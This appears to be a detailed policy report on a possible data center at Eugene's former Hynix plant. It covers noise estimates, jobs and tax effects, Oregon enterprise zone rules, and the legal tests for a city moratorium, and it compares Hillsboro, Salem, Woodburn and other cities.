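Manufacturers commonly specify about 75 decibels at 23 feet for a generator in a sound-reducing enclosure. The calculation below uses the distance rule to estimate the noise from one such generator and from 34, enough to supply 84 megawatts if each produces 2.5. Walls, hills and wind would change these estimates.

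| Distance | One generator | 34 generators |
|---|---|---|
| 23 feet | 75 dB | – |
| 740 feet | 45 dB | 60 dB |
| 1,470 feet | 39 dB | 54 dB |

Oregon's industrial noise rule typically limits noise outside homes to 55 decibels by day and 50 at night. The state stopped enforcing the rule in 1991 and left enforcement to local governments. One generator being tested would meet the night limit at 740 feet, but all 34 running in an outage would exceed it even at 1,470 feet, which is about the distance from the center of a square 200-acre site to its edge. The Hynix property isn't square, and a developer could build on the vacant land closer to homes.

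Fans could matter more because they run constantly. If a bank of cooling equipment produced 60 decibels at 100 feet, the sound would be about 42 decibels at 800 feet, loud enough to hear on a quiet night. This supports Beyond Toxics' statement that the hum can carry hundreds of meters. But the guide gives no decibel readings, so its examples from other cities cannot show how loud a data center would be in west Eugene.

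The guide also quotes neighbors' reports of "headaches, vertigo, nausea, sleep disturbances, ear pain and hypertension". Sleep disturbance is the most plausible of these. The World Health Organization's European office has recommended keeping outdoor night noise below 40 decibels to protect sleep. Research also links long exposure to road and aircraft noise with high blood pressure and heart disease, though this is indirect evidence about data centers. Reports of vertigo, nausea and ear pain deserve investigation, but complaints alone cannot establish a cause. Researchers would need to measure the noise at people's homes, including low frequencies that ordinary readings underweight, and compare residents' symptoms with those of similar people who live farther away.

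Developers can reduce noise with walls, mufflers, and larger fans that turn more slowly. These work best when they are part of the original design, because adding them later costs more and may restrict airflow. Dry cooling saves water but needs more fans, so a Eugene data center that used it might make more noise. The city could require a noise study before construction and noise readings at the property line afterward, with every fan running.

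## What would a data center bring in jobs and taxes?

A data center filling the former Hynix plant might employ about 240 people, compared with the 1,400 workers Hynix laid off in 2008. It could also add millions of dollars a year in local property tax if its owner got no exemption. Oregon has paused one of the exemptions a data center in Eugene might use, but another is still available.

### Who makes the case for data centers

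The trade group Data Center Coalition created Oregon Connects, which runs ads promoting data centers in the state. The ads describe the industry as "committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't," according to OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026).

Amazon told legislators in September that it had invested billions of dollars in rural Oregon. The City of Hermiston's *Greater Hermiston Enterprise Zone* describes the company's first campus there as one of the largest private investments in the city's history. David Sykes, who chairs the Morrow County commissioners, wants counties to decide for themselves, though he would not tell OPB whether he favored more data centers. His predecessor, Jim Doherty, said Amazon's community spending is "not philanthropy" because the company receives tax breaks.

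In a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, Oregon members of Congress acknowledged that data centers "create good union jobs." Building unions do not appear to have campaigned publicly for a data center in Eugene, though their members would probably do much of the construction.

The best local argument for the data center is that the plant has produced almost nothing since 2008. The current owner's operations there were dormant by September. If no manufacturer wants the building, the realistic alternative to the data center's 240 jobs may be almost no jobs.

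### Construction work and permanent jobs

The usual estimate of permanent jobs comes from a 2024 study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. Several data center representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building may have about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. Because this estimate comes from the industry, it is unlikely to be too low.

Oregon had 7,600 direct data center jobs in 2025, according to *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee*, a presentation by the state's economic development agency, Business Oregon (Albertine and Held, 2026). Counts of the state's data centers range from 111 to 135, so the average is 56 to 68 direct jobs each.

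The jobs pay well. Albertine and Held put average pay at $213,000, but that average may include software engineers who would not work at a site like Hynix. Amazon's Umatilla County project is a better guide. It has 383 jobs with average pay of about $121,000, according to Business Oregon's *Oregon Strategic Investment Program (SIP) Projects* (2025).

Construction employs many more people than operation does, but for a much shorter time. Industry representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 people work on a site at the peak, and that a building takes 12 to 18 months to complete. If the workforce averaged half its peak for 15 months, one building would provide about 940 years of work, equal to 50 permanent jobs lasting 19 years. Reusing the Hynix plant would probably take less labor than a new building, and some of the workers would come from outside Lane County.

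Data centers also support jobs at suppliers and local shops, but estimates of how many differ widely. The City of Hillsboro cites figures from the accounting firm PwC that imply about four such jobs in Oregon for every data center job. Business Oregon estimates the indirect contribution at 1.7 to 2 times the direct one. For 240 data center workers, PwC's ratio would mean about 990 additional jobs and Business Oregon's would mean 410 to 480, though not all of them would be in Eugene.

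Researchers reported in Fortune (2026) that data centers can increase growth and jobs, mostly where the local economy is already urban and developed. They studied counties before and after their first data center opened and compared them with similar counties. That is encouraging for Eugene, which has more contractors and suppliers than a small town. Experience in rural Oregon is mixed. A Crook County school official told Philomath News that data center jobs had brought families and more students to the district, while Hermiston's superintendent had seen no big influx.

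### How many jobs per acre?

The number of jobs per acre matters because the city intends the E-1 zone for firms with many employees on their land. Two calculations that have circulated in Eugene differ by a factor of about 20.

Beyond Toxics' upper figure of 50 long-term jobs on 120 developable acres comes to 0.4 jobs per acre. In a letter to Lookout Eugene-Springfield, Manselle applied the Virginia figure to the whole plant:

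- 1,200,000 square feet ÷ 250,000 × 50 workers = 240 workers
- 1,200,000 square feet ÷ 43,560 square feet per acre = 27.5 acres
- 240 workers ÷ 27.5 acres = 8.7 workers per acre, or about nine.

Manselle's arithmetic is right, but the 27.5 acres are floor area, spread over several stories and buildings. The figure excludes the plant's parking, roads and open land. The table shows how the answer changes with the acreage.

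| Area | Acres | 50 jobs | 240 jobs | 1,400 jobs (Hynix, 2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant's floor area | 27.5 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 51 |
| Site without the developable land | 80 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 18 |
| Developable land only | 120 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Whole property | 200 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 7 |

The campaign's figure is probably too low for a fully built site, because it divides roughly one building's workers by the acreage of a site with room for several buildings. The data center company Flexential planned 358,000 square feet on 20 acres in Hillsboro, according to The Columbian, which would come to 3.6 workers per acre at the Virginia staffing rate. The statewide average is similar. Brannan (2026), in *How revelations like $450M tax breaks created a powerful opposition movement*, estimates that Oregon's data centers cover roughly 2,000 acres, which works out to 3.8 direct jobs per acre.

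A reasonable estimate for a data center on the Hynix property is therefore about one to four jobs per acre, depending on how much of the vacant land the developer used. Hynix had seven jobs per acre at the end of its operations, but fewer earlier. GlobeSt (2001) reported that a 10% increase in its workforce would have been about 90 jobs, which implies around 900 employees at the time, or 4.5 per acre.

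The smaller project planned in 2012, with 300,000 square feet of data center space, would employ about 60 people at the Virginia rate.

### How an enterprise zone exemption works

In an enterprise zone, a qualifying business pays no local property tax on new investment for at least three years. New buildings, additions and newly installed machinery qualify, but land and previously used property do not, according to the City of Cottage Grove. At the Hynix site, the owner would still pay tax on the land and the old factory, but the servers and cooling equipment, which would make up most of the new value, could be exempt.

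To qualify for the basic exemption, a business must add one full-time job in the zone or increase its workforce there by 10%, whichever is greater. A company with no employees in the zone must add at least one job.

Even a three-year exemption is valuable for equipment that loses value quickly. Suppose a company replaces its servers every five years and their taxable value falls by a fifth of the original price each year. The first three years would account for 80% of the tax due over the servers' life. Hillsboro requires companies to pay tax on exempted equipment for at least one year before replacing it. It does not exempt the same equipment twice, but a company can apply for a new exemption on the replacements.

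Eugene's first enterprise zone lasted from 1987 to 1997 and attracted 57 companies. Hynix made the largest investment, $1.66 billion, according to the City of Eugene. It received a three-year tax exemption on its original plant. In 2001 it failed to get a two-year extension, then asked for another exemption on $156 million of new equipment without adding the required 10% more jobs. The plant closed seven years later.

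The City of Eugene set up a second enterprise zone in 2005 that covered 4,908 acres, according to its *West Eugene Enterprise Zone* (2005). The city's *Analysis of Committee Recommendation* shows that the recommended boundary included all of the first zone and adjoining industrial land. The city calculated that the zone would hold 89% of the industrial land inside Eugene's urban growth boundary.

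The Hynix plant is very likely in the current zone, because Hynix used the first zone for it and sellers have advertised the neighboring land as part of the current one. A buyer would still need to check the current map. In its 2023 list of sites, the City of Eugene placed the former particle board plant on North Danebo and a 25-acre parcel on Stevenson Way in the zone, but did not say whether the land beside Hynix was in it.

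### What House Bill 4084 paused in 2026

Governor Tina Kotek backed House Bill 4084 to extend the maximum tax exemption in urban and suburban zones from five years to ten. Representative Nancy Nathanson of Eugene proposed excluding new data centers, according to the Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026). The final law went further and temporarily barred new data centers from even the basic exemption.

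The pause began on June 5, 2026, and lasts until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session ends. That could be fall 2027 or later, according to *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Projects already approved keep their exemptions. When the pause ends, data centers will be able to get exemptions of at most three years, because the law also bars them from getting extensions. Legislators could change either rule in 2027.

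The law did not affect two other programs. One gives exemptions of up to 15 years in rural zones, which would not help a developer in Eugene. The other, the Strategic Investment Program, gives large investments a partial exemption for 15 years. Most of those investments are worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but Business Oregon's *Oregon Strategic Investment Program (SIP) Projects* includes one of about $60 million. A large data center at the Hynix site might qualify, subject to a county process and state approval.

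The pause therefore covers a small part of the tax that data centers avoid. Albertine and Held put that tax at $39.1 million in standard enterprise zones, $233.6 million in rural zones and $32 million, after fees and other payments, in the Strategic Investment Program. Standard zones account for about 13% of the $305 million total. Davis Wright Tremaine puts the total at more than $450 million, perhaps because its figure covers a different year or does not subtract companies' payments.

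### What Hillsboro gave up and received

Hillsboro, where data centers have clustered for years, offers the best evidence in Oregon of whether they benefit a city financially. As of March 2026, it had 18 data center sites, built or under construction, on 429 acres. The companies at those sites owed $61.1 million in property tax in 2025, or about $142,000 per acre. That is a substantial sum from businesses that place little demand on local schools and roads.

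Hillsboro's data centers and their tenants had property valued at roughly $11 billion for tax purposes in 2025, of which about $7.2 billion was exempt. Tualatin Riverkeepers, in *Data Centers: What Hillsboro Isn't Telling You*, put the tax forgone for 2026 at $85 million. The group opposes the tax breaks, but its figure is plausible because it implies a tax rate of about 1.2% on the exempt value.

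Hillsboro recovers part of the loss through fees. A company pays up to 33% of the exempted tax in the first three years and up to 50% in years four and five, and less if it provides more jobs. It also pays 15% to schools in the last two years. The city spends its share on job training, scholarships and small business support, so the money does not replace lost funding for police or parks.

Whether the exemption was a good bargain depends on how many companies would have come without it. If they all would have, Hillsboro and other local bodies gave up most of the $85 million for nothing, but if none would have, the $61.1 million is a gain. The Columbian reported that Hillsboro began limiting the tax breaks in 2016 and that construction continued, which suggests some companies needed less help than they got.

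The rush of applications before the state pause also suggests this. Hillsboro received 17 applications from eight companies after the legislature passed the bill in March. Seven were for data centers already operating, and ten were for sites the companies had already bought for data centers. The companies had therefore chosen Hillsboro before applying, though they may have chosen it expecting the exemption.

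The land-use group 1000 Friends of Oregon sued Hillsboro and Washington County on June 22 to cancel those 17 tax breaks, according to Bartholomew (2026), in *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court*. The state's largest teachers' union, a Hillsboro city councilor, local farmers and Tualatin Riverkeepers joined the suit. The plaintiffs argue that staff rushed the approvals without public notice or proper council oversight. They also say staff had no authority to grant exemptions that outlast the zone program; Hillsboro's zone expires in June 2028.

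City officials say state law requires them to approve any application that meets the rules in force when a company applies. News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling by December 6. Whoever wins, Eugene would be safer setting its own conditions before the state pause ends, because state law might not let staff refuse an application after that.

### Did data centers cost Hillsboro schools $128 million?

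Action Network's *Oregon Statewide Data Center Moratorium Petition*, which the Democratic Socialists of America paid for, correctly states that the Hillsboro School District lost $128 million in 2024 but wrongly attributes the loss to "data center tax abatements".

Washington County estimates that the district lost $128.6 million to the Strategic Investment Program in 2023–24. None of the three Washington County projects on Business Oregon's list for that program is a data center. Two are by the chip maker Intel and one is by the drug company Genentech.

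Data centers in Hillsboro use the enterprise zone, which cost the district $14.2 million that year, a figure that includes buildings under construction. Other businesses also use the zone, so the data centers' share was smaller. The petition therefore overstates their effect by a factor of at least nine.

Schools across Oregon share the loss from a tax break in Hillsboro, because the state pools local property tax with state money and divides it among districts. For the same reason, Eugene's schools would keep only part of any extra tax from a local data center.

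### When would a data center pay for Eugene?

The 12 data center businesses with tax exemptions in Hillsboro had an average of $600 million in exempt property each. In Eugene's first enterprise zone, the typical exemption was worth about 1.3% of the investment per year. At that rate, a $600 million data center without an exemption would owe about $8 million in its first year, in addition to tax on the land and old buildings. The amount would fall as the equipment aged, unless the owner kept replacing it.

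| Tax treatment | Local revenue from new property, first year |
|---|---|
| No exemption, as during the pause | $8.0 million |
| Enterprise zone exemption with Hillsboro's maximum fee | $2.6 million |
| Strategic Investment Program, on terms like Amazon's in Umatilla County | $1.4 million |

The last row assumes that local governments would collect the same share as in Umatilla, where Amazon saved $46.1 million in property tax in 2023–24 and paid about $8 million in tax and program fees.

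Eugene's city government would get part of this money. In Hillsboro, roughly 30% of the revenue lost to enterprise zones would have gone to the city, and the rest to schools, the county and other bodies. A similar share of $8 million would be about $2.4 million a year.

A data center would most likely benefit Eugene if it used the old factory, received no tax exemption and left the vacant land for other employers. The city would gain tax revenue and some well-paid jobs from a building that has stood mostly idle for 18 years. The deal would be much worse for Eugene if a data center took the 100 acres next door with a 15-year tax exemption, because that land is the city's largest site for an employer with more workers.

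Electricity prices could still cancel the benefit. If EWEB undercharged an 84-megawatt data center by 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the center ran at 79% of capacity on average, EWEB's other customers would lose about $8 million a year. That is as much as the new property would bring in with no tax exemption.

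## Can an Oregon city legally impose a moratorium?

Yes, but the city must give the state 45 days' notice, hold a public hearing and adopt written findings that meet a demanding test. Eugene would have trouble passing that test now, because no developer is known to have applied to build a data center and the city has already ruled one out at the Hynix site. Amending the land-use code would probably take longer than adopting a moratorium, but an amendment would be easier to defend and would not expire.

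### What a council must do first

The rules on moratoriums are in sections 197.505 to 197.540 of the *Oregon Revised Statutes*. The Oregon Legislature wrote them in 1980, mainly with housing in mind, and later extended them to other development. Their statement of purpose says that moratoriums can harm property owners and the economic plans of neighboring governments, but that they "may be both necessary and desirable", particularly when limited in duration and scope.

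Before adopting a moratorium, a council must:

1. notify the Department of Land Conservation and Development, the state planning agency, in writing at least 45 days before the final public hearing
2. make written findings that justify the moratorium
3. hold a public hearing on the moratorium and the findings.

If Eugene sent its notice on December 14, it could not hold the final hearing until January 28, 2027, which would give developers more than six weeks to file applications. Hillsboro gave the public only a day's notice of its July meeting to prevent a rush of applications, according to *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026). A city can give the public such short notice because the 45-day notice goes to the state, but a developer who follows the council's discussions may still anticipate a moratorium.

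The council cannot avoid these steps by telling staff to set data center applications aside. *Data Center Potential Policy Options* (Johnson and Huegel, 2026) gave Clackamas County's commissioners the same warning. A local government that makes a practice of delaying or withholding permits must adopt either a formal moratorium or a strategy for providing the missing public facilities. This rule does not apply when a city refuses a project because it conflicts with the code, so the September 8 ruling was not a de facto moratorium.

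### The two legal grounds

A city can base a moratorium on a shortage of public facilities that would otherwise occur while the moratorium is in effect. It must find:

- how far the demand expected from new development would exceed the facilities' capacity, which facilities are already over capacity, and how much capacity is already committed
- that the moratorium is reasonably limited to the areas where the shortage would occur
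- that any program for sharing out the remaining capacity meets housing and economic development needs as much as possible.

Without such a shortage, the city must show a "compelling need". For land in a city or land available for its expansion, it must find:

- that existing rules and other laws cannot prevent "irrevocable public harm" from development in the affected areas
- that the moratorium does not unreasonably restrict the supply of needed housing or of commercial and industrial facilities
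- why other ways of achieving its aims are unsatisfactory
- that the harm it would prevent outweighs its adverse effects on other local governments, including shifts in demand for development, and on where people live
- that the city has enough resources to finish the necessary changes to its plans, rules or procedures before the moratorium ends.

On either ground, the city must have substantial evidence for its findings, but it needs only "reasonably available information" and does not have to commission research that would be unreasonably slow or expensive.

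### How long a moratorium can last

| Ground | Initial period | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling need, urban land | Up to 120 days | Up to six months each |
| Shortage of public facilities | Up to six months after the city adopts a program to correct the shortage, which is due within 60 days | Up to three, of up to six months each |

A moratorium based on a shortage could therefore last about 26 months, while one based on compelling need could last about ten months with a single extension.

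The statute limits a moratorium's initial period to 120 days and an extension to six months. The City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) correctly gives the six-month limit, while Bartholomew reported that the Hillsboro council could add another 120 days. An extension of 120 days would also be lawful, because a council may choose one shorter than six months.

To extend a moratorium based on compelling need, the council must give the state 14 days' notice and hold another hearing. It must find that the problem still exists and that the city is making reasonable progress toward solving it, and it must set an end date.

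It is less clear whether a council can extend this kind of moratorium more than once. A sentence in the 1990 version of the statute expressly allowed this, but legislators have since removed it without limiting the number of extensions. The safest plan for Eugene would be to finish its work within one extension.

The 120-day limit applies to urban land and land available for urban expansion, and the statute sets no equivalent limit for rural land. This difference matters for the Lane County petition for a moratorium extended to 240 days. The county would still need a work plan and schedule for its rural land.

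### Why campaigners want action before an application arrives

Under Oregon law, a city generally judges an application by the standards in force when the applicant first submitted it. This protects an applicant who has paid for designs and studies from a council that changes the rules after seeing the project, so a code amendment could come too late to affect a data center whose developer had already applied.

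A moratorium can prevent this by stopping new applications while the city writes new rules. In *Davis v. City of Bandon* (Richardson, 1991), landowners complained that the city had used a moratorium to defeat the rule on pending applications. The Court of Appeals upheld the moratorium, reasoning that existing laws can be inadequate in exceptional circumstances and that cities need a way to suspend them briefly. But it agreed with the landowners that legislators meant the procedure "to be used rarely".

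Attorney Bill Kloos's July request probably did not entitle his client to review under the existing rules, because he asked what the code allowed rather than applying for a permit. If the client or another developer filed a complete application, the city generally could not apply amendments the council adopted later. Hillsboro's moratorium likewise let projects continue if their developers had already applied.

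The rule is less of a threat to Eugene than to a city whose code expressly allows data centers, because an application filed in the E-1 zone today would be judged under current rules, which the city interprets as prohibiting the project. But the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA) might interpret those rules differently.

### Could Eugene show a shortage of public facilities?

Eugene would have a weak case on this ground. The statute covers facilities for which cities must make public facilities plans, chiefly water, sewer and transportation systems. The shortage cases in *Moratoria*, a digest of Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals decisions, concern water, sewers and roads. None concerns electricity, so the city probably could not cite a shortage of electricity, the resource a data center would strain most.

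A water shortage is a more promising justification because LUBA has accepted shortages of treatment, storage or distribution capacity, without requiring the source itself to be running short. The Eugene Water & Electric Board (EWEB) has only one treatment plant. But an 84-megawatt data center would draw at most about 4% of the capacity of the second plant EWEB plans to build. The city would also struggle to show that a data center would cause a shortage before the moratorium ended, because no project has been proposed. OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026) describes a city that fits the shortage requirement better, because its officials doubted that it could supply enough water.

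### Could Eugene show irrevocable public harm?

The best guide to "irrevocable public harm" is a dispute in Bandon, on the Oregon coast. The city adopted four moratoriums in a row in 1989 and 1990 to prevent houses from being built on 18 acres overlooking a seabird refuge. It hoped to buy the land for a park with state and federal money.

LUBA struck down Bandon's first moratorium. The board found in *Davis v. City of Bandon* (Holstun 1990) that the city had relied on needing time to decide whether a moratorium was warranted, which was not enough. Bandon's later findings were better, and LUBA upheld the third moratorium. The board rejected the city's claim that any house would irrevocably damage the site, because the city had not explained why its existing building limits were inadequate. But it accepted that new houses would probably end the effort to fund the park, and that losing such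 an unusual site would be irrevocable harm.

Eugene's closest equivalent to Bandon's harm is the loss of scarce employment land, such as the 100 acres beside the Hynix plant. Noise, exhaust and water use are weaker comparisons, because the city can regulate them or require an operator to correct them. Higher electricity bills may not count, since the Court of Appeals described Bandon's harm as a "land use consequence" and EWEB can address bills through its prices.

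The council's best argument would be that its protection against data centers is uncertain. The code does not mention them, the September ruling covers only one zone, and LUBA could overturn that ruling. If a developer applied before the council acted and then persuaded LUBA that data centers were allowed, Eugene would have to judge the project under rules written without data centers in mind. The city might lose a large site and have little chance to set conditions. The courts might give the council some latitude, since in Richardson the landowners' strong disagreement was not enough reason to reject Bandon's idea of public harm.

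A landowner's best argument against a moratorium would be that Eugene's existing rules already prevent the harm, because they do not list data centers as a use in any employment or industrial zone. Bandon's zoning, in contrast, allowed houses. One owner there had already applied to build, and another appeared ready to. Eugene has received an inquiry but no known application.

On the present facts, the landowner has the stronger argument. The council would also take a risk by declaring its code inadequate to keep data centers out, because Kloos's client could quote that finding in a dispute over the September ruling. The council could reduce the risk by limiting the moratorium to zones the ruling does not cover. It could also find only that the code could not control a data center's effects if LUBA decided the use was allowed.

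A new inquiry about one of the city's industrial sites, or a LUBA decision against the city, would strengthen the council's legal case by making the harm easier to show. By then, however, the 45-day notice might give the developer time to apply before a moratorium took effect.

### Would Eugene meet the other tests for compelling need?

The hardest remaining test is showing that alternatives to a moratorium are unsatisfactory, because the council could amend the code instead. In *Kovash v. Columbia County* (Ryan 2015), LUBA struck down a moratorium on marijuana businesses. The county had wanted to wait for new state rules so that it would not have to write zoning twice, but it had itself found that zoning could address the harms. LUBA ruled that administrative convenience did not justify avoiding the normal planning process, and noted that the county was pausing some businesses that state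 law did not yet allow.

That decision is a warning to councils that want to wait for the legislature's 2027 session. Clackamas County Commissioner Diana Helm proposed a moratorium lasting until lawmakers could take up data centers, according to OPB's *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* (2026). Eugene would need a better reason than waiting for the legislature. It could argue that a developer might apply before the city finished amending its code, but it would have to explain why it had not started an amendment after receiving Kloos's request in July. The city would not have to discuss every conceivable alternative, because Richardson rejected that demand in the Bandon case.

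The test on commercial and industrial supply should be easier to meet, because a moratorium limited to data centers would leave the same land open to factories, laboratories and warehouses. The council would need to exempt ordinary server rooms, as Hillsboro did.

Eugene would also have to consider whether a moratorium would push data centers into Springfield or rural Lane County. The city could reasonably find that the effect would be small, because no developer is known to be looking for another site. Its case would be weaker if a developer were already comparing sites in the area.

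The last test concerns staff and time. LUBA accepted fairly general findings from Bandon, which had hired a special attorney and whose planner had started work on new rules. Eugene should therefore assign staff and set a schedule before adopting a moratorium. Hillsboro reassigned staff and warned that work on housing rules might slow. It also left design standards until after the first 120 days, so Eugene might need to start by deciding where data centers can go.

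Hillsboro's public explanation would be a risky model for Eugene's findings. Hillsboro said it had found enough potential concerns about data centers to justify studying them, but had not concluded that they were harmful. LUBA rejected similar reasoning in Bandon's first moratorium, although Hillsboro's full findings may contain more than its public explanation. To make sound findings, Eugene would name the harm, cite the code provisions that might fail to prevent it and explain why a code amendment could not take effect soon enough.

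### How opponents could challenge a moratorium

A city, county, special district or state agency can appeal a moratorium to Oregon's Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA). So can people whose interests it substantially affects, such as landowners it prevents from developing their property. They have 21 days to appeal after the decision becomes final. LUBA reviews the evidence the council had and cannot replace the council's factual findings with its own if substantial evidence supports them. It does not consider whether the moratorium follows Oregon's statewide planning goals. If the moratorium violates the statute, LUBA must invalidate it.

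An appeal can take longer than the initial moratorium. LUBA invalidated Columbia County's moratorium 141 days after the county adopted it, when the original 120 days had ended. The decision still mattered because the county had extended the moratorium for six months.

A legally weak moratorium could also stay in force if nobody appeals. If no developer has plans in Eugene, there may be no one willing to pay for a case. A developer who arrived after the 21-day appeal period could not challenge the original decision but could still challenge an extension. Other councils have been willing to act without an obvious project. Hood River's council, for example, sought a moratorium although the city had no parcel large enough for a standard data center, according to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*.

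A defective moratorium might not stop a data center application filed while it was in effect. During Bandon's first moratorium, landowners represented by Kloos filed an application and argued that if LUBA invalidated the moratorium, the city would have to apply the earlier rules. LUBA found no reason to reject that argument when it let their appeal proceed. A developer in Eugene could try the same approach.

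### How the alternatives compare

| Tool | Time to put in place | How long it lasts | How opponents can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium for compelling need | At least 45 days | 120 days, plus an extension of up to six months | Appeal to LUBA under the moratorium statute |
| Council resolution interpreting the code | Possibly weeks | Until the council changes it or a successful appeal overturns it | Appeal to LUBA, which defers to a plausible interpretation |
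| Code amendment | About two months on Hillsboro's schedule; six to nine in Clackamas County | Until the council or state law changes it | Appeal to LUBA, including under statewide planning goals |
| Conditional use permits | Code amendment first, then usually months for each application | Usually as long as the use continues and meets the conditions | Appeal of each decision to LUBA |
| EWEB terms for large users | Depends on EWEB's commissioners | Until they change the terms, or for the length of a contract | Probably in court |

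A resolution could only interpret the existing code. The council would have to amend the code to set a new size limit or require a noise study.

Oregon requires a planning commission hearing before a council amends its code, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* (2026). Hillsboro planned for 62 days between its public notice and the council's second reading. That is 17 days longer than the 45-day notice the state requires for a moratorium, which weakens the argument that Eugene would need a moratorium to gain time. But Hillsboro had made the work a top priority, and Eugene might take much longer.

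The amendment would need to define data centers carefully. Designers at an April meeting said that industry, planners and government do not define "hyperscale" consistently, according to the Oregon governor's advisory committee's summary, *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 3* (2026). Eugene would do better to set limits in megawatts or square feet. The designers also described growing interest in converting existing buildings, so a rule covering only new construction could miss the Hynix plant.

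Opponents could argue that an amendment conflicts with Goal 9, Oregon's statewide planning goal for economic development, which requires cities to keep a 20-year supply of land for industry and other uses. Eugene could reasonably respond that excluding one use would leave the land available to other employers. State planners told the committee that data centers may be appropriate under Goal 9 where a city has suitable industrial land, but that does not mean every city must accept them. Bartholomew reported that some Oregon cities already prohibit data centers through their codes.

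The marijuana cases also suggest that zoning is safer than a moratorium. A year after striking down Columbia County's moratorium, LUBA upheld two Jackson County ordinances that set the types of land where growers could operate (Shorr, 2017, *Diesel v. Jackson County*). The cases involved different laws and arguments, so they do not guarantee that LUBA would uphold a data center ban. The legislature could also override Eugene's amendment in 2027. For that reason, Johnson and Huegel advised Clackamas County to wait, but waiting would leave Eugene's code uncertain.

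Conditional use permits would suit a council that might accept a data center on the right terms. The city could hold a hearing on each project and set conditions on generators, cooling, noise and construction traffic. Morrow County, which does not require these permits for data centers on industrial land, generally approves projects that meet its written standards. Its planning director said construction can bring 800 to 1,200 trips a day and that the normal land-use process does not fully address that traffic. Eugene would still need clear criteria, because it could not refuse a project that met them just for being unpopular.

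EWEB's commissioners could adopt terms for large users without a zoning process. In 1996 LUBA ruled that EWEB's policy of asking for a building permit before installing a water meter was not a moratorium, because it did not delay or deny development. A flat refusal to serve any data center would be riskier, since a developer could argue it had the same effect as a moratorium.

### Why a moratorium cannot become a permanent ban

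Under the statute, a moratorium based on compelling need can last only while a city completes changes to its plans, rules or procedures. Each extension must have an end date and evidence of progress, so the council could not keep renewing a moratorium just because it still opposed data centers.

A city also could not avoid the limits by adopting a series of new moratoriums. Oregon's Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA) treated Bandon's third moratorium as an extension because it continued the earlier restrictions with almost no changes. Holstun warned that the city could not use moratoriums solely to wait for uncertain park funding, but the board upheld the third one because Bandon was also preparing new land-use rules.

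The permanent ban that Beyond Toxics prefers therefore requires a code amendment. A moratorium could stop new applications while the council wrote the amendment, but if the moratorium expired before the amendment took effect, the old code would apply to data centers again.

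## What have other cities and the state done?

Seattle and at least four Oregon cities paused new data centers in 2026. Woodburn's position was closest to Eugene's because no developer had applied to build there. Seattle is a better comparison on electricity because, like Eugene, it owns its utility. In October, Governor Tina Kotek told state regulators to pause some environmental permits for data centers. That pause affects private land but may do little in Eugene. The legislature could go further in 2027 with a statewide moratorium.

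| City | Trigger | What the pause covers | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsboro | Tax breaks and loss of industrial land | Data centers above 20% of a site or 20 MW; earlier applications exempt | 120 days from July 27 | New zoning rules in October; vote on an extension scheduled for November 17 |
| Salem | A proposed $5 billion data center | – | – | Three town halls planned from September |
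| Woodburn | Doubts about water capacity | All new applications | 120 days from September 14 | City study of the effects |
| Hood River | Code had no rules for data centers | All applications | April to the end of 2026 | Renewal in November |
| Seattle | Five proposals totaling 369 MW | Data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes | One year | City study; separate electricity rates |

### How Hillsboro used its pause

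Hillsboro has 35 data centers, more than any other Oregon city, and at least seven more sites under construction or seeking permits, Bartholomew reported. City officials had welcomed the industry for years. Mike Rogoway, a business reporter for The Oregonian, said in KLCC's *Just say no to data centers* that opinion changed abruptly in the spring, when companies applied for a series of tax breaks reaching into the 2050s. Mayor Beach Pace first described the tax breaks as economic development. On July 27 the council voted unanimously for a moratorium at a special meeting she opened.

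Most speakers that day supported it, but the Washington County Chamber of Commerce, the Westside Economic Alliance and three unions representing electricians, carpenters and other workers did not. The chamber wanted the council to consult businesses and wait for the governor's advisory committee to finish. Waiting would have given companies months to apply under the old rules, which the council was trying to prevent.

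Portland General Electric and the clean energy group Renewable Northwest objected to including battery storage, which they said makes the power supply more reliable. Councilors agreed that batteries differ from data centers but paused both to study them. One reason for Eugene not to pause battery storage is that large batteries could replace diesel generators during short outages.

The moratorium came too late to affect much of Hillsboro's industrial land. Data centers already occupied about 440 acres, and projects on about 60 more acres could go ahead because their developers had already applied.

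In the first phase of its code rewrite, Hillsboro defined data centers and decided where to allow, limit or prohibit them. The council scheduled the final reading for October 6, which was 71 days after it adopted the moratorium, and approved the rules unanimously that month, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). The second phase covers design and environmental standards, which could include building heights, buffers and green building requirements. City staff wanted local studies first so that these standards could withstand a legal challenge.

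Hillsboro's council was due to vote on November 17 on whether to extend the moratorium from November 24 to late May 2027. It is unclear whether the extension passed. Even if it failed, the October rules would remain in force, not the old code. Eugene could get the same protection by deciding first where data centers may go and leaving design standards for later.

The City of Hillsboro said its goal was to allow data centers "in strategic ways" that benefit the community and support local manufacturers and other employers, while Eugene's campaigners prefer a permanent ban.

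### Why Salem's moratorium may have come too late

Salem had much less warning than Hillsboro. Verrus, a California company, planned a data center costing about $5 billion on 32 acres of state land at the Mill Creek Corporate Center. City planners knew about the project, but the city had a nondisclosure agreement with Verrus, and neither the City Council nor residents had heard of it, according to Rogoway.

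He said the project would employ 73 people on Salem's last large piece of industrial land. If it used only the 32 acres, that would be 2.3 jobs per acre, within the range of one to four that seems reasonable for the Hynix property.

Residents protested at the Salem council's July 27 meeting, the same day Hillsboro adopted its moratorium. Three days later, Kotek canceled the land sale, but it was unclear whether she could stop the project itself (Dake, 2026, *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center*). The developers filed plans for private land nearby just before the Salem council met on August 3 to vote on a moratorium.

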